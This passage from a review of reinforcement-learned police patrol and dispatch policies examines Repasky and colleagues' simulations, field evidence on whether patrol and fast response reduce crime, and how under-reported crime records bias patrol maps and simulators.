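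Repasky and colleagues emphasise that only joint learning does well in both settings. But they trained a separate policy for each, so the results show that the method can adapt to different workloads, not that one policy could handle a quiet evening turning into a busy night.

In the quiet setting, the policy that learned only dispatch lost 53.5 calls per run, eight times as many as the simple rule, and its average response was slightly slower. One possible reason is that the reward penalises a lost call only lightly. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Repasky and colleagues don't make the connection. It can't be the full explanation, because the joint policy learned from the same reward and lost only 3.7 calls.

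How they chose the final policies may have contributed. After each training round, they measured the average response time in 100 simulated runs, and in these grid experiments they kept the version with the lowest average. A lost call has no response time, so it doesn't raise the average. The dispatch-only policy kept for the quiet setting came from the seventh of 50 rounds.

The experiment also included two types of call, one taking an average of one step at the scene and the other an average of three. The simple rule prioritises the longer type. In the busy setting, the joint policy did best on the short calls but less well on the long ones. Repasky and colleagues suggest that learned dispatch may prioritise quick jobs because they lower the average response time.

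A simpler explanation may be that the learned dispatcher has no way to give long calls the priority they get under the simple rule, because the program's input, as described, includes each waiting call's location and waiting time but not its type. The reward doesn't include priority either. If the long calls were the serious ones, the average response could get faster while the people who most needed help waited longer.

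### Would parked cars do as well?

Random movement is a weak baseline for patrol. Verlaan, Birks and van der Mei (2025) show this in *The Effect of Police Deployment Strategy on Emergency Response Times* by simulating a Dutch police district. They replayed the public's calls from 2019 on the district's actual road network, with one to ten units in each of its four areas.

Units that waited at central points reached urgent calls 35 percent faster on average than units that patrolled at random. Units that stayed where their last call ended were 13 percent faster. In nearly every comparison, four units at central points did better than ten using either of the other strategies. The advantage shrank when there were many calls, because the units had less time to return to their posts.

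A rough calculation suggests that parking would work well on the simulated grid too. In a seven-by-seven beat, a unit parked at the centre is on average 3.4 steps from a randomly placed call, compared with 4.6 steps for a unit at a random place. Parking therefore saves about 1.1 steps whenever the beat's own unit is free and at its post. Learning patrol saved 0.83 steps in the quiet setting.

A rule that needs no training, such as waiting in a central spot, might have matched the learned patrol, but Repasky and colleagues didn't test one. Their reward gives no credit for being visible, so parking for the whole shift would be a good solution if it shortened the drives to calls. A police force that wants visible patrols would need to add visibility to the reward.

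### Three beats in Southwest Atlanta

A more realistic test used the 154-place map of three beats in Southwest Atlanta, with one unit per beat. Repasky and colleagues used about 90,000 calls for service from January 2009 to January 2012 to estimate where calls come from.

They also simulated real patrols using the recorded tracks of police vehicles. They counted how often vehicles moved between each pair of neighbouring places, and the simulated units preferred the most common moves. Calls were assigned in the order they came in, each to the nearest free unit.

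| Policy | Average response (minutes) | 75th percentile | 95th percentile | Lost calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real patrols | 11.7 | 16 | 22 | 110 |
| Random patrol, simple dispatch | 11.4 | 15 | 21 | 104 |
| Learned patrol only | 11.3 | 15 | 21 | 107 |
| Learned dispatch only | 9.50 | 12 | 22 | 99 |
| Both learned | 9.39 | 12 | 22 | 92 |

Joint learning cut the average response time by 2.3 minutes, or 20 percent, compared with the imitation, and lost 18 fewer calls out of about 1,250. Repasky and colleagues conclude that learned policies could bring substantial improvements in the real world.

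However, the imitation is based on only two days of vehicle tracks. It was slower than random movement, so it probably leaves out much of what officers know about their beats. Its dispatch rule is a simple queue, not a record of what Atlanta's dispatchers did. The 20 percent improvement is therefore over a rough model of Atlanta's police, and the improvement over their actual performance could be quite different.

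Nearly all of the faster response comes from learning dispatch. Adding learned patrol cuts response time by about seven seconds and lost calls by about seven per run. Learned patrol without learned dispatch is hardly better than random movement. The benefit of learning the two together in this test is mainly a small reduction in lost calls.

The faster average also doesn't help the people who wait longest. Three-quarters of answered calls get a unit within 12 minutes instead of 16, but the 95th percentile stays at 22 minutes, one minute longer than with random patrol and simple dispatch.

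These percentiles include only answered calls. Even the joint policy lost more than 7 percent of all calls, so if lost calls were counted, the 95th percentile under any of the five policies would be a call that no unit reached. When choosing the final policies for this test, Repasky and colleagues did limit lost calls, but they allowed up to 25 percent more than the simple rule lost.

### How the simulated workload differs from a real one

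The simulated Atlanta units receive 15 calls an hour and spend an average of five minutes at each scene. The 90,000 real calls average about 3.4 an hour, even if they all came from these three beats. The simulation therefore has more than four times as many calls per hour, but they are far shorter than the half-hour jobs in Green and Kolesar's Brooklyn precinct.

Xing and colleagues give more recent figures for Atlanta, based on calls from 2021 and 2022. The city's busiest zone has 12 beats and gets about 18 calls an hour. They calculate that the zone would need at least 19 cars to keep up, even if any car could take any call, which implies about an hour of work per call. With 12 cars, one for each beat, the backlog would keep growing.

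This matters because dispatch is easiest to improve when there is a choice of free units, and in the simulation units finish their calls quickly. When every car in a zone is busy, the dispatcher can still choose which caller comes next, but most of the wait is for a car to come free, as in Portland. Testing the policies with fewer, longer calls would show how much of the 20 percent remains.

Ambulance researchers have reported larger gains from a similar combination. In *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025) train a program to choose which ambulance to send and where it should wait after the job. They calculate the best decisions for past calls as if the dispatcher had known every call in advance, then train the program to imitate those decisions without that knowledge. In tests with San Francisco's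 emergency calls, the program cut the mean response time by up to 30 percent compared with current practice.

Their set-up avoids the problem with lost calls. If an ambulance is free, the program must send one promptly. Otherwise, the call waits in a queue until an ambulance takes it. The average therefore includes every caller, and the program can't improve it by abandoning someone.

Atlanta has also tried a much simpler change, which was to redraw its patrol zones. Wang and Xie, who co-wrote the joint study, had earlier helped with this project, which Georgia Tech's *Data-Driven Policing* describes. The police adopted the new zones in March 2019. *Data-Driven Optimization for Atlanta Police-Zone Design* reports that response times to high-priority calls fell by 5.8 percent. This figure compares data from before and after the change, so other changes in the city may have affected it. But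 it was measured with real officers, and the new zones required no learned policy to direct them.

### Changing the weights between areas

Repasky and colleagues also tried to make response times more equal between areas. They used a simulated map in which one group of 20 places produces about two-thirds of all calls, because each gets ten times as many calls as each of the 99 places in the other group. The groups differ only in how often incidents happen, not in race or income, so the experiment can't show how the method would affect racial or income disparities.

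The researchers changed the reward by multiplying each penalty by a weight for the area the call came from. They trained one policy with equal weights and another with half the weight on the larger, quieter area:

| Policy | Busy area: response (steps) | Quiet area: response (steps) | Gap | Busy area: lost calls | Quiet area: lost calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 9.07 | 12.0 | 2.96 | 63.5 | 30.8 |
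| Learned, equal weights | 8.11 | 11.8 | 3.66 | 49.3 | 38.8 |
| Learned, half weight on quiet area | 8.95 | 11.7 | 2.75 | 63.4 | 29.9 |

Learning with equal weights widened the gap. Most calls come from the busy area, so faster responses there improve the total reward the most.

Changing the weights reduced the gap in average waits between the busy and quiet areas from 3.66 to 2.75 steps, almost entirely by making the busy area wait longer. The busy area's average rose from 8.11 to 8.95 steps, while the quiet area's stayed near 11.7, so the change did little for the area with the longer waits.

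The quiet area did benefit in other ways. It lost about 9 fewer calls per run, and its 95th percentile response time fell from 26 steps to 24, although the busy area lost 14 more calls. The reweighted policy was slightly faster on average than the simple rule in both areas, but its 95th percentile was two steps worse in each.

The change helped the quiet area, which is strange, because halving that area's weight reduces the penalty for its long waits and lost calls and so should give units less reason to go there. Yet units spent 1.4 times as long in the quiet area as in the busy one, compared with 0.93 times under equal weights. If they had divided their time in proportion to the areas' sizes, they would have spent about five times as long in the quiet area. Repasky and colleagues don't explain why a lower weight would have this effect.

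Their choice of final policies may be part of the answer. They compared versions from different training rounds and picked ones that balanced response times and coverage without losing too many calls. The equal-weight policy came from round 66 and the reweighted one from round 36. An earlier version of the reweighted policy had the most equal response times of all, but they rejected it because it lost a very large number of calls.

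With only one chosen policy for each set of weights, the effect of the weights can't be separated from the effect of that choice. Training several policies with each set would help. Trying a higher weight on the quiet area would also help, and is the more obvious way to shorten waits there.

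## Do coverage and fast response reduce crime?

Rewarding patrol presence or quick arrival serves public safety only if these prevent harm in practice. Researchers have tested both, mostly in studies unrelated to reinforcement learning. The results vary widely with where patrols go, how long they stay and what kind of call they answer.

### Spreading patrol over a whole beat

The best-known patrol experiment found no benefit. In *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment*, Kelling, Pate and colleagues (1974) sorted 15 beats with about 148,000 residents into five matched groups of three. In each group, one beat kept its usual single car, one got two to three times as much patrol, and one got no patrol, so cars entered it only to answer calls. After a year, they found no significant effect on crime in surveys of victims, and only one difference in police records, which they attributed to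 chance. Fear of crime and response times didn't change either.

Police presence differed less between the beats than planned. Cars from the unpatrolled beats drove along the edges of those beats and through neighbouring ones, and residents still saw police answering calls. Officers also spent about as much of their uncommitted time on things unrelated to police work as on driving around. Kelling and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that visible police never reduce crime.

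In *Police presence, rapid response rates, and crime prevention* (2021), the economist Sarit Weisburd found that police presence had a large effect on crime in Dallas. She used the GPS positions of the city's patrol cars throughout 2009 to study what happened when a car left its beat to answer a call elsewhere. Simply comparing beats with many and few police would be misleading, because police go where crime is. A 10 percent drop in presence raised crime in the beat by 7 percent. According to the magazine City Journal, she used only outside calls that weren't about crime, which makes it less likely that a single crime wave caused both the absence and the increase.

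The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft with the same title (Weisburd, 2015) estimated the increase at 1.2 to 2.5 percent. If the published figure held for large changes, doubling patrol would cut crime by more than a third, and the Kansas City researchers should have noticed a drop that large. The draft's figures imply a cut of 8 to 15 percent, which an experiment with five beats at each level could easily miss. The beats in both cities cover about two square miles, so beat size doesn't explain the difference in results.

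### Concentrating patrol on small places

Hot-spot policing puts officers in the few places, often single blocks, where much of a city's crime happens. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2012 review in which 80 percent of such projects reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence* (Basford, Sims and colleagues, 2021) reports that later reviews, covering more than 40 experiments, also find benefits. Some of these projects used far more officers than most forces can spare. In one Philadelphia trial, foot patrols covered hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and violent crime fell by 23 percent.

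Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, used GPS signals from police radios to study a large programme in Montevideo, Uruguay. They divided the city into 200-metre cells and compared cells that joined the programme with cells that never did. In the four weeks after a cell joined, police were present there for an extra 763 minutes a week, an increase of 48 percent. Robberies fell by 23 percent, from about 0.25 to 0.19 per cell per week, or roughly one fewer robbery for every 230 hours of added police presence.

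Cabrera and colleagues found no detectable rise in robberies in the adjoining cells, which counts against the common objection that hot-spot policing simply moves offenders round the corner, although they may have gone further away. In cells that stayed in the programme for at least six months, robberies stayed lower throughout those months.

The Montevideo study wasn't a randomised trial. Analysts chose cells with many robberies, and a cell chosen after an unusually bad spell would probably improve anyway. The chosen cells showed no sign of a different trend in the four weeks before they joined, but that is a short period to check. The programme also brought extra pay, new shifts and closer supervision, so the extra minutes may not explain the whole reduction.

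### How long a visit has to last

Patrol can deter crime after the officers leave, because offenders don't know when the officers will return. Basford and colleagues describe Christopher Koper's 1995 analysis of patrols in Minneapolis, which found that this effect was greatest for visits of about 15 minutes, with diminishing returns after that. They also describe a trial in Western Australia where visits averaged 13.8 minutes and crime rose noticeably after four days without a visit.

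Basford and colleagues ran a trial in Southend-on-Sea, an English seaside town. Each day for 90 days, they randomly chose which of 20 violent hot spots, each about 150 metres across, would get a police visit. On each visit, two officers parked their car in plain view and walked around for 15 to 20 minutes. Hot spots averaged 0.09 street-visible offences on days with a visit, 31 percent fewer than the 0.13 on days without one.

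The whole trial recorded only about 200 offences, so the percentage is imprecise. Because the trial compared the same places on different days, it understates the effect of a visit if the visit still deters offenders the next day, and overstates it if offenders merely wait a day.

The same police force had earlier tried a less intensive version across Essex. Over 19 months from October 2013, it sent officers to 6,000 areas, each 200 metres in radius, for an average of ten extra minutes a day for one week. The researchers found no fall in crime, according to their brief for the Cato Institute. They could rule out an effect even half as large as the one earlier researchers had found when police heavily guarded places after terrorist attacks.

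The two English results are compatible. An Essex area was more than five times as large as a Southend hot spot and got less patrol time, so each square metre got roughly an eighth as much patrol. The Essex police also chose areas for home burglaries, while Southend's patrols targeted violence in public places. But the Essex researchers found no effect on street crime either, so the type of crime probably doesn't fully explain why the results differ.

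### Patrols sent by a forecast

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested forecasts in three divisions of the Los Angeles police on 510 days. A program and a crime analyst each marked 20 boxes, 150 metres square, where they expected burglary or car crime. The program combined each box's crime rate over the past year with a temporary rise after each new crime, like the aftershocks of an earthquake. Each day, officers received one of the two maps at random, and commanders asked them to spend their spare time in the marked boxes. The officers didn't know there were two kinds of map.

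The program's boxes contained 4.2 percent of the target crimes on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2 percent for the analysts' boxes. Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the program's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent "as a function of patrol time". CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, gives the figure as 7.4 percent per 1,000 minutes of patrol. The effect of patrols using the analysts' maps was less than half as large and wasn't statistically significant.

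The 7.4 percent comes from relating crime to the time officers spent in the boxes, not from comparing the two kinds of day. The published counts work out at about 7.8 target crimes a day with the program's map and 7.7 with the analysts', a gap well within chance. Nobody set the patrol time at random, and officers have less time for the boxes on days with a lot of crime, which makes patrol look more effective than it is. The same bias should affect the analysts' days, however, so the stronger relationship on the program's days is still some evidence in its favour.

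A 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, also compared two ways of choosing where to patrol. Police in some districts targeted blocks where a model predicted property crime, while police in similar districts targeted recent hot spots. Both groups received overtime money. RAND, which evaluated the trial, found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups. Neither this trial nor the one in Los Angeles included districts without targeted patrols, so they show little about whether such patrols reduce crime.

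Ratcliffe and colleagues tested different ways of acting on a crime forecast. Every day, a program picked three squares, 500 feet a side, in each Philadelphia police district. The researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five. One group carried on as usual, and in the other three, officers heard about the squares at roll call. Two of those three groups also got a car to patrol the squares for eight hours, marked in one group and unmarked in the other.

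With marked cars, property crime in and around the squares was 31 percent lower than expected, and 40 percent lower in the eight hours after the car left. Unmarked cars and roll-call briefings made no meaningful difference. This suggests that the visibility of police matters, but the crime counts are small. Under normal policing, the areas in and around the squares had about 14 property crimes per district in three months, so a 31 percent cut means about four fewer. CrimeSolutions concludes that on balance the experiment didn't have its intended effects.

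The officers couldn't stay inside such small squares, partly because of one-way streets, so Ratcliffe and colleagues included the surrounding squares when they counted crimes. The software varied the squares slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place every day was boring.

The results give a rough idea of how much patrol it takes to avoid one crime:

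| Place | Added presence | Change in crime | Hours per crime avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southend | One visit of 15 minutes | −31% (street-visible offences) | 6 |
| Philadelphia | Marked car, 8 hours a day for three squares | −31% (property crime) | 170 |
| Montevideo | 109 minutes a day per cell | −23% (robbery) | 230 |
| Essex | 10 minutes a day for a week | None detected | – |

The last column excludes driving to the hot spots in Southend and any effect after the car left in Philadelphia, and it counts different crimes in each place. One likely reason for the gap is how much policing each place already had. Southend's hot spots normally had about two minutes of policing a day, while Montevideo's cells already had nearly four hours.

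### What a faster response achieves

Many criminologists have long believed that response time hardly matters, because victims often take so long to call that the offender has already left. This belief comes largely from a 1970s Kansas City study, which found no link between police travel time and arrests.

*The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates* (Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2018) uses data on more than 300,000 crimes in Greater Manchester and reaches the opposite conclusion. Each division there sends its own response officers, often from a station, so neighbouring addresses on opposite sides of a division boundary can be very different distances from the stations that serve them. The paper compares crimes within cells of about 556 by 332 metres and uses these differences in distance to estimate the effect of delay.

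A 10 percent increase in response time made police 4.7 percentage points less likely to clear a crime, which usually means charging someone. That is a large effect, since police clear only 38 percent of these crimes. When officers arrived sooner, they made more arrests at the scene, and victims and witnesses were more likely to name a suspect.

A simple comparison of fast and slow responses in the same data gives only 0.49 points. Police may respond faster to difficult cases and more slowly when a security guard is already holding a shoplifter, which would hide some of the benefit of speed. But Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier also suggest that distance delays officers most for crimes where speed matters most. If so, a force that sped up all its responses would gain less than 4.7 points.

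They also tried to reproduce the Kansas City result by making their data resemble that study's. They counted only immediate arrests, sorted response times into three broad groups and used a much smaller sample. With all three changes, the link between response time and arrests was no longer statistically significant, so the Kansas City study may have missed a real effect.

Clearing more crimes does not necessarily prevent future ones. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier estimate that hiring another response officer would prevent future crime costing 170 percent of the officer's pay, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how much crime each clearance prevents.

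DeAngelo, Toger and Weisburd (2021), in *Police Response Time and Injury Outcomes*, measured a more direct benefit of fast response. They studied 20,933 calls about violent disturbances in Dallas in 2009, all with the same priority. To separate the effect of delay from the seriousness of the call, they used the number of police cars that happened to be within 2.5 miles. A 10 percent longer response raised the chance of an injury by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of about 30 percent. The effect was concentrated among women. Faster responses were also associated with fewer repeat offences at the same address.

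A weakness of this result is that the sample includes only calls that led to a crime report, which is fewer than one in five. If officers who respond slowly write fewer reports about incidents without injuries, the share of reported incidents with injuries rises even if no more people are hurt. DeAngelo and colleagues found no significant effect of response time on reporting, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of a report. A drop of that size would produce the whole result if all the missing reports were for incidents without injuries.

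Their other comparisons make this explanation less likely. They found a similar effect when callers reported robberies, burglaries and thefts in progress, but none when callers reported these crimes afterwards. A faster arrival should prevent injuries only if the incident is still going on.

### Costs that the rewards leave out

A patrol policy sets where officers go but not what they do there, so two routes can earn the same reward even if one leads to friendly conversations and the other to dozens of searches. In Los Angeles, officers chose their own tactics in the boxes, and the trial recorded their time but not their stops. A later analysis compared arrests by race.

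Police stops can harm people who have done nothing wrong. In *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men* (2014), Geller, Fagan and colleagues surveyed 1,261 young men in New York and found that those who reported more police stops also reported more symptoms of anxiety and trauma. The survey can't show that the stops caused the symptoms, but a planner who leaves stops out of the reward treats this possible harm as zero.

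Deterrence doesn't necessarily require many stops. In Southend, the researchers told officers to talk to people rather than look for chances to stop and search them, and offences still fell. Patrol can also have benefits that crime figures don't measure. In an experiment in Newark, New Jersey, foot patrols had no effect on crime but made residents feel safer, according to WHYY's *The police experiment that changed what we know about foot patrol*.

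### Which rewards fit the evidence

The evidence best supports visible patrol time in a short list of high-crime places. A reward could reasonably start by crediting visits of about 15 minutes to places 150 metres across, with less credit for extra time where police are already common. The Málaga reward only partly fits this design, because it gives a separate bonus for each new 50-metre cell above the threshold. A patrol can therefore collect nine bonuses by spending 90 minutes in an area the size of a Southend hot spot. One visit there probably deters crime in all nine cells, and the patrol could use the remaining time to reach an isolated hot spot.

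The case for revisit penalties depends on how long deterrence lasts. The Australian trial suggests it lasts for days, at least after short visits to hot spots, while the Málaga penalties apply within a single shift. Idleness is easy to calculate from GPS records, but none of these trials shows that shortening the longest gap between visits across a whole map reduces crime.

There is weaker evidence for requiring a minimum amount of patrol in every large area, as the Singapore timetables do. The Kansas City experiment found no benefit from patrol spread over beats of about that size. The Dallas results do suggest that crime rises when a car leaves its beat, but Repasky and colleagues' reward reflects this harm only if the car's absence slows later responses.

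The evidence on response time supports a penalty that rises fastest in the first few minutes, at least for incidents in progress. Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier use the logarithm of response time, so a delay from 5 to 10 minutes matters about five times as much as one from 14 to 16. A reward with a 15-minute target penalises only the second delay. The share of responses within a target is therefore a poor measure of the benefit of arriving sooner.

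None of these studies establishes the right balance between coverage and fast response. The two Dallas studies, which both examine the city's police cars in the same year, show how the goals conflict. Sending a car to a violent disturbance may prevent an injury there while crime rises in the beat it leaves. A police force that had measured both effects on its own streets would still have to decide how many burglaries are as bad as one injury.

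## What do crime records leave out, and where do they enter a learned system?

A reward that sends patrols to high-crime places needs a measure of crime, which in practice is usually police records. An offence must pass several steps to appear in them, and some offences drop out at each step.

### From offence to record

For an offence to enter the data, someone first has to notice it, and a person whose phone was stolen may assume they lost it. A victim or witness then has to report it, unless police discover it themselves. An officer decides whether to record it and how to classify it, so the same forced shed door might count as burglary, theft or damage. Finally, the record needs a location that a computer can place on a map. In Málaga, about one report in five could not be mapped.

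*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (2024) attributes about 80 percent of reports to victims or witnesses and about 6 percent to police at the scene. Most of the rest come from alarms, offenders and other officials.

The number of records from a place therefore depends on more than the number of offences:

records = offences × (share reported + share discovered) × share recorded

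The discovered share covers only offences that nobody reported. If all three shares were the same everywhere, the records would undercount crime but still rank places correctly. The ranking goes wrong when victims in one area report less, police spend more time looking in one area, or officers treat similar reports differently.

Differences in recording can be hard to tell apart from differences in reporting. The 2024 paper cites research in Kensington. There, a complaint usually got past the police if a middle-class resident made it but not if a white working-class resident did, and people in racially mixed communities complained less readily. A map of recorded crime would show too little crime in both the white working-class and the racially mixed areas, but for different reasons.

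Officers can also upgrade or downgrade an offence. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe simulations by Jeffrey Brantingham that added or removed between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes in a dataset. Adding 10 percent noticeably changed the parameters of a forecasting model, but a larger share had to be removed to have the same effect. Brantingham did not compare the places the model selected, and even a small change in parameters could move a street on or off a short list of hot spots.

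### How much goes unreported

The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a large sample of people about crimes against them, including those they did not report to the police. The first column of figures below comes from *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025). The other three group victims by where they live and come from *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025).

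| Offence | Reported, 2024 (%) | Urban, 2020–23 (%) | Suburban, 2020–23 (%) | Rural, 2020–23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 75 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| Robbery | 73 | 63 | 49 | 73 |
| Aggravated assault | 69 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| Burglary or trespassing | 41 | 42 | 43 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 40 | 32 | 39 | 46 |
| Other theft | 25 | 20 | 28 | 31 |
| Rape or sexual assault | 24 | 13 | 29 | 52 |

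The 2024 figures are imprecise because they come from only half the usual sample. The other half answered a redesigned questionnaire. In one year, the reporting rate rose from 42 to 73 percent for robbery and fell from 46 to 24 percent for rape and sexual assault, probably more because of the sample than because victims behaved differently. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026), published in October 2026, doesn't include reporting rates.

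The mix of offences alone can distort a map. Málaga's target map counts every type of crime equally. At reporting rates like the American ones, a street with 100 car thefts would have about 75 records, and a street with 100 other thefts would have about 25.

The survey's place categories are too broad to show how neighbourhoods within one city differ. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes mixed results from smaller studies. Victims in disadvantaged neighbourhoods report fewer simple assaults, but one study found no such pattern for robbery or aggravated assault. In another, victims reported 44 percent of assaults in which both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25 to 33 percent for other racial combinations. A planner therefore can't correct a map by assuming that poor or Black neighbourhoods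 always report less.

The effect of trust on reporting is also uncertain. Füstös (2024), in *Trust in the Police and Willingness to Report Crimes*, points out that criminologists long assumed that people who trust the police report more crime, but rarely tested this. Powell found that US reporting rates had stayed constant over 30 years, even though people since the mid-2000s have been twice as likely to name the police as their main reason for not reporting. Reporting rates in particular neighbourhoods could still have changed.

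Akpinar and colleagues cite a finding that people whom police had approached on their own initiative were less likely to report a later crime, especially if they were African American or poor. Patrols that stop many people could therefore reduce the number of reports from an area without reducing crime there.

### Why drug offences and burglaries differ

Burglary victims usually find out about the crime and may call the police. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so most records of it exist because an officer found the drugs.

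Suppose victims report 41 of every 100 burglaries in an area and patrols discover one more. Doubling patrols might lead them to discover two, which would raise burglary records from 42 to 43. If patrols discover 2 of every 100 drug offences and nobody reports any, doubling patrols would raise drug records from 2 to 4. The extra patrols might also deter some burglaries, in which case burglary records would fall while drug records rose.

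Drug records therefore partly reflect past police activity. Burglary records depend much less on patrol, but they omit more than half of burglaries, and the missing share may vary between neighbourhoods.

### Oakland's drug records

The best-known study of this problem, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), compared drug crimes in the police records of Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. Lum and Isaac made the estimate by applying drug-use rates from a national health survey to an artificial population that matched the city's demographics.

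Recorded drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many arrests as places outside the clusters. Estimated drug use was much more even across the city and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran a published forecasting algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold a version of the program from the Los Angeles trial. The algorithm used the drug records to choose which map squares police should target on each day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups. The algorithm had no information about race, but the locations in the records were enough to produce the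 difference.

The weakest part of the study is the estimate of where offences happen, because people don't always use drugs at home. Lum responds to this objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, noting that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession and citing research suggesting that most drug use takes place indoors. The other third or so includes drug dealing, which she agrees is less likely to happen near home. An estimate built from demographics and national survey rates would also miss a local drug market, so part of the evenness in the estimate comes from the method. Still, these errors would have to be very large to account for a 200-fold gap.

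PredPol objected that it didn't use arrests or forecast drug crime. Lum replies in the same FAQs that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that she and Isaac chose drugs because they could compare the records with a health survey. No equivalent survey exists for most crimes. Their result is strong evidence about drug records, but doesn't show how distorted burglary records are.

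Two years after the Oakland study, PredPol's founders compared arrests in Los Angeles and found that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots (The Markup, 2021). This is useful evidence that the software made arrests no more unequal than the analysts did. It can't show that either set of hot spots was right, because analysts often work from the same police records as the software.

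Semsar and colleagues later found that the direction of the bias can differ between cities. In their simulation of Baltimore, PredPol's method and a simpler map of past crime both sent more officers to White neighbourhoods on average when trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019. But a simulation based on police records can't show whether those neighbourhoods had more crime or only more complete records.

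### Hot spots from victim reports in Bogotá

PredPol's defence left open whether forecasts based only on victims' reports would be accurate. Akpinar and colleagues tested this with a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The setting was realistic, since Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos had already built a forecasting model of the same type to help allocate the city's police (*Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling*, 2018).

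Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents in the city's 19 urban districts. In the first half of 2014, between 5 and 18 percent of people had been victims of a crime, depending on the district, and between 13 and 33 percent of those victims had reported it.

Akpinar and colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes, in which each crime could trigger others nearby, and matched the number in each district to the survey. They then made a second dataset by randomly deleting crimes until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. This let them compare the reported crimes with the full set, which no real city has.

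The researchers trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported crimes. Each day for 189 days, each model picked the 50 one-kilometre-square cells where it predicted the most crime. The researchers repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

The model with complete data picked about the right number of hot spots in every district. The model with reported crimes did not:

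| District | Victims (% of residents) | Reporting rate (%) | Hot spots picked, as % of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18 | 13 | 20.4 |
| Kennedy | 13 | 28 | 126.1 |

Usaquén has more crime per resident than Kennedy, but multiplying each district's crime rate by its reporting rate gives only 23 reports per 1,000 residents in Usaquén, compared with 36 in Kennedy. Counting only the top 50 cells increases the error, because a forecast that is slightly too low can exclude a cell entirely.

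A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy before the model picked it. A simpler model that averages past crimes in each cell made similar mistakes, so the problem isn't limited to PredPol's type of forecast.

The researchers also tried dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but didn't reliably pick the right cells. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have 20 crimes. At a reporting rate of 13 percent, one cell might by chance have one report and the other four. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of about 8 and 31 crimes, so the correction raises both numbers but one is still four times the other.

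The errors in Bogotá didn't follow class lines. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, had a lower reporting rate than Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and a rate of 17 percent. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate may be low partly because burglary and theft make up more of its crime.

The crimes in this study are artificial, and the survey recorded where victims lived, not where the crimes happened. The simulation also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many patrols a real police force would misplace. But the forecast hot spots were in the wrong places even though the forecasting model was nearly the same as the process that generated the crimes, which is about the best case for a forecaster.

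### Where the records enter a patrol policy

A learned patrol policy can inherit these errors even if it contains no crime forecast, most directly through the target map in the reward.

If two cells in Málaga's zone 3 have 40 offences each, but victims report 30 percent in one and 20 percent in the other, the map gives them values of 12 and 8. Palma-Borda and colleagues' reward sets the threshold for the large bonus at 10, so a first visit earns 51.2 in the first cell and loses 6.7 in the second. The policy therefore favours the first cell and avoids the second, although the two are equally dangerous and their reporting rates differ only moderately.

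Testing on the same data can't reveal this, because the coverage index ranks cells by the same counts, so a patrol loses little or no score by skipping the second cell. Testing on later reports would show whether the map had gone out of date, but it wouldn't reveal under-reporting if victims in the second cell still reported only 20 percent of crimes.

Records also enter through the simulator, which needs a rule for where incidents happen. Repasky and colleagues estimated theirs from Atlanta's calls for service. In the earlier example with a park and a railway station, two-thirds of calls came from the station, so the unit learned to wait there. Suppose the park has as many emergencies as the station, but people there are half as likely to call. The simulator would generate the same calls, and the unit would still learn to wait at the station.

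That policy is still right for a unit that only answers calls, but not for one that is also meant to prevent crime, because the park has as many incidents as the station. Every further test in the simulator repeats the omission. Fresh calls from the real city would show whether the simulator predicts future callers well, but they would also leave out people who decided not to call.

A simulator can model crimes and reports separately. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) does this for Bolivia by generating crimes, then giving each one a chance of being reported that depends partly on trust in institutions and protection for witnesses. If trust improves, reports can rise while crime stays the same. A patrol simulator built this way could train a policy on the reports and then count the unreported crimes its patrols missed.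 That count would depend on the assumed reporting rates, but the designer would at least have to state them.

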